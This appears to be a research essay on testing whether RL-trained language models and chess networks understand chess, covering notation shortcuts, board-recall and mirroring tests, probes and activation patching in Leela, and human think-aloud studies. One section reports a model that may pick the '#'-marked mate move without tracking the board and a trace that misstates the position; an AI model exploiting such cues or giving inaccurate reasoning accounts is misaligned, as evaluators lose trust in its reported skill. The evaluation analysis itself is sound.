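The best support for Hwang and colleagues' explanation may come from Dionisopoulos and colleagues. Their models with the most chess SFT learned during RL to play legal moves without seeing a list of them. When Hwang and colleagues removed the list, their models learned nothing useful.

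### What the notation gave away

The list may also have helped by marking which moves give checkmate. Hwang and colleagues wrote moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which chess books use. SAN names the piece and its destination, and marks captures with `x`, checks with `+` and checkmates with `#`. In one of the printed prompts, the list of legal moves includes `Qg7#`. A model could learn to pick the move marked `#` without knowing where any piece stands. The trace for that prompt describes the checkmate as "direct but risky", and the model then plays it.

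When Hwang and colleagues switched to UCI notation, which has no such marks, performance fell substantially. They suspect this is because SAN is more common in pretraining data. The missing marks could explain the drop just as well, and a run using SAN without the marks would help separate the two explanations.

The marks don't show whether a capture is safe. In another printed position, White's queen on e5 can take an undefended rook on d4. The trace, from Qwen2.5-7B after RL with the dense reward, lists this capture among "more defensive moves" and recommends taking the pawn on d5 instead. Black's pawn on e6 protects that pawn, so White would lose a queen for a pawn. The trace also mentions two queens and a rook on the first row, but the board has only one queen, and the first row holds only White's king.

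### Tests to repeat at every checkpoint

Researchers can test what a model knows about the board separately from which move it chooses, and repeat the same tests throughout training. Scoring all 64 squares can overstate what the model knows. An ordinary move changes only two of them, so a model that copied the old board would get 97% right after one move. It's better to score only the squares that changed, or to ask about single squares and relationships, such as whether a piece is protected.

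Another good test is to ask the model for legal moves without giving it a list to choose from, but asking for one move per position isn't enough. The ChessArena model became much better at producing a legal move, but almost half of the moves it listed for a given piece were illegal. A test should also include many positions where an unusual rule matters.

One example comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), who tested a network of about 270 million parameters in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. The network had learned to imitate Stockfish's moves without writing any reasoning. On 1,000 puzzles with unusual combinations of pieces, it made only four illegal moves, all of them attempts to move a pinned piece. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the error rate was 1.2% in those and zero in the rest.

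The main purpose of their study was to test the network on positions unlike any in its training data. They removed every training position that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones. In Chess960, a variant of chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The last row of the table covers artificial boards where White has two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king:

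| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Unusual puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
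| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network's knowledge of the rules carried over well, but its choice of moves seems to have carried over much less well, except in the puzzles. The last two columns exaggerate this difference. A puzzle usually has one good move, while a player with three queens may have dozens of winning moves, and almost any sensible move wins with many knights and rooks against a lone king. Disagreeing with Stockfish is therefore a poor sign of bad play in these positions, and the drop in the chance of winning would be a fairer measure for comparing checkpoints.

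In whole games on Lichess, the network was rated 1550 at standard chess and 1571 at Chess960, which suggests that shuffling the starting pieces barely hurt its play. But against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect the results differ because Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games, while human players can't use their memorised openings in Chess960. The Lichess result may therefore show that the network and its opponents both got worse, so a test of transfer needs a standard that stays the same across tasks.

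The network did worst at Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. But its input contains only the position, so the input couldn't indicate that the goal had changed. A language model's prompt could include the new rules, which would make Horde a better test of whether a language model can adapt.

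These tests are also informative during training. The network first learned to make a legal move on ordinary boards, then on unusual ones, and only later gave high probability to all the legal moves. Researchers would have missed the last change if they had measured only whether the network's chosen move was legal.

A simpler test is to mirror a position from left to right. If neither side can castle, this changes nothing about the game except the names of the squares. The rook position from the first section becomes:

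`1k6/ppp5/8/8/8/8/PPP4r/1K1R4 w - - 0 1`

In the mirrored position, the checkmate is `d1d8` instead of `e1e8`. A model that finds one but usually misses the other is relying on something other than the relationships between the pieces. If the accuracy gap between original and mirrored positions shrinks during RL, that would be decent evidence that the model's understanding, in the first sense, improved.

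Transfer to other subjects is harder to interpret. ChessArena's gains on logic puzzles, for example, say little about how well its model understands chess.

### Why a probe needs an intervention

Internal evidence often starts with a probe, a small model that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output). *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models trained only on sequences of chess or Othello moves learned to keep track of the board. This is informative because the models had to work out the board from the moves. If the prompt already gives the position as a FEN string, finding the positions of the pieces inside the model is much less surprising.

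Jenner and colleagues looked for the network's own next move, which the input doesn't contain. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine, without its usual search program. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

A probe predicted this kind of follow-up move with 92% accuracy before White had made the first move. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the 92% accuracy didn't come from the probe alone.

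However, a probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The network might compute the follow-up as a by-product and choose its move for other reasons, just as a trace can contain a good argument that played no part in the decision. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to alter that information and see what happens to the output.

Jenner and colleagues did this with activation patching. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They ran Leela on both boards, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run.

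When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the follow-up square to the destination of the first move. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Together with the probe, this is strong evidence that Leela sometimes uses future moves to choose its current one. It doesn't show that Leela does this in ordinary positions, because the researchers selected hard puzzles.

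They also examined only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and along several lines of play, though this varies a lot with the position.

### A correct internal solution can lose

An internal calculation can have a causal effect on the move without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, Leela would have played the right move if stopped at an intermediate layer, but its final output was wrong.

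Leela's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved, and patching the follow-up square still had an unusually large effect. In one puzzle, cutting the connection found by Jenner and colleagues reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead raised the probability of the correct move, but not enough for Leela to play it.

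Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, since 87% of these solutions involved a sacrifice. They changed the activations in a late layer so that Leela gave less weight to its opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But on a general set of puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than recover solutions Leela had already found. It may simply have made Leela play more aggressively, which helps when many puzzles involve sacrifices.

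This complicates comparisons across training. If a late checkpoint solves more puzzles than an early one, it may look ahead better, or it may have stopped overriding moves that the early checkpoint had already found. Either change would raise the score, but only the first would mean the internal model had improved. To tell them apart, researchers would need to run the probes and interventions on both checkpoints, using the same positions. For a language model, they would also have to decide where in the trace to run them, since the model computes new activations for every token.

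### What chess players say while they think

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot showed chess players of different strengths the same unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) reports the results, which include those of the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The masters chose better moves, as de Groot expected, but they didn't calculate deeper, as he had thought they would.

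According to Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, the only other clear differences de Groot reported were that grandmasters decided sooner and got their bearings faster. However, his main comparison involved only five grandmasters and five weaker experts, so he could easily have missed moderate differences. Gobet repeated the experiment with one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels:

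| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2317 | 2101 | 1903 | 1699 |
| Average depth, counting each side's moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Positions considered | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before starting to calculate | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

With more players, average depth did increase with skill, by about 0.6 moves per 200 rating points. Masters also considered fewer first moves than Class A players and returned to the same one more often. The number of positions and the maximum depth didn't differ reliably. The longest line, at 23 moves, came from a Class A player who, Gobet suggests, didn't know when to stop.

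Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, ran the experiment again with two positions and 22 players, from grandmasters to Class A. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts.

These differences would be hard to see by comparing two protocols. Judging by the spread in Gobet's data, and assuming a normal distribution, a random Class B player would calculate deeper on average than a random master about 22% of the time, even though the master is rated over 600 points higher. A random expert would calculate deeper than a random master about 44% of the time.

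Similarly, the search trees of Shen and colleagues' chess models didn't get deeper during RL, although the models' moves improved. But those models came to consider more alternatives, while Gobet's masters considered fewer. More candidate moves in a trace could therefore mean either better search or a failure to recognise the good move, and you can't tell which by counting them.

### Finding skill without asking for the reasoning

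Differences in skill were much clearer when De Groot showed four players positions for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct the board from memory. On ten comparable positions, the grandmaster and the master each got about 93% right, the expert 72%, and the weakest player 51%.

One of the master's errors helps explain how he did this. The experimenter had set up one position incorrectly, leaving Black without a bishop. The master reasoned that Black couldn't be a piece down and tried to work out where the bishop must be. He was using his knowledge of typical chess positions to fill in what he hadn't seen.

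William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this idea in *Perception in Chess* (1973) by adding positions with the pieces placed at random. Their master remembered far more than weaker players when the positions came from real games, but that advantage disappeared with the random ones. So the master didn't have a better memory in general. He recognised familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks. (Later studies sometimes found that stronger players also have an advantage on random positions.)

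Gobet reports that chess players' ratings explained 72% of the variation in performance on a recall test, but only 29% of the variation in the quality of the move chosen in his own experiment. Part of this gap arises because the recall test involved players with a wider range of ratings, and because one move in one position is a very noisy measure of skill. Still, a task that doesn't involve choosing a move can reveal a surprising amount about chess skill.

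A language model that receives a FEN string can copy it, so the same recall test wouldn't work. Researchers could instead give each checkpoint a list of moves from the start of a game and ask where the pieces are, using both real games and games made of random legal moves. A model that tracks the board by applying the rules should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on familiar patterns should do worse on the random games.

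That result would count against a model's knowledge of the rules, but not necessarily against its understanding of chess as a whole. Chase and Simon's master also did much worse on random positions, even though he understood the game.
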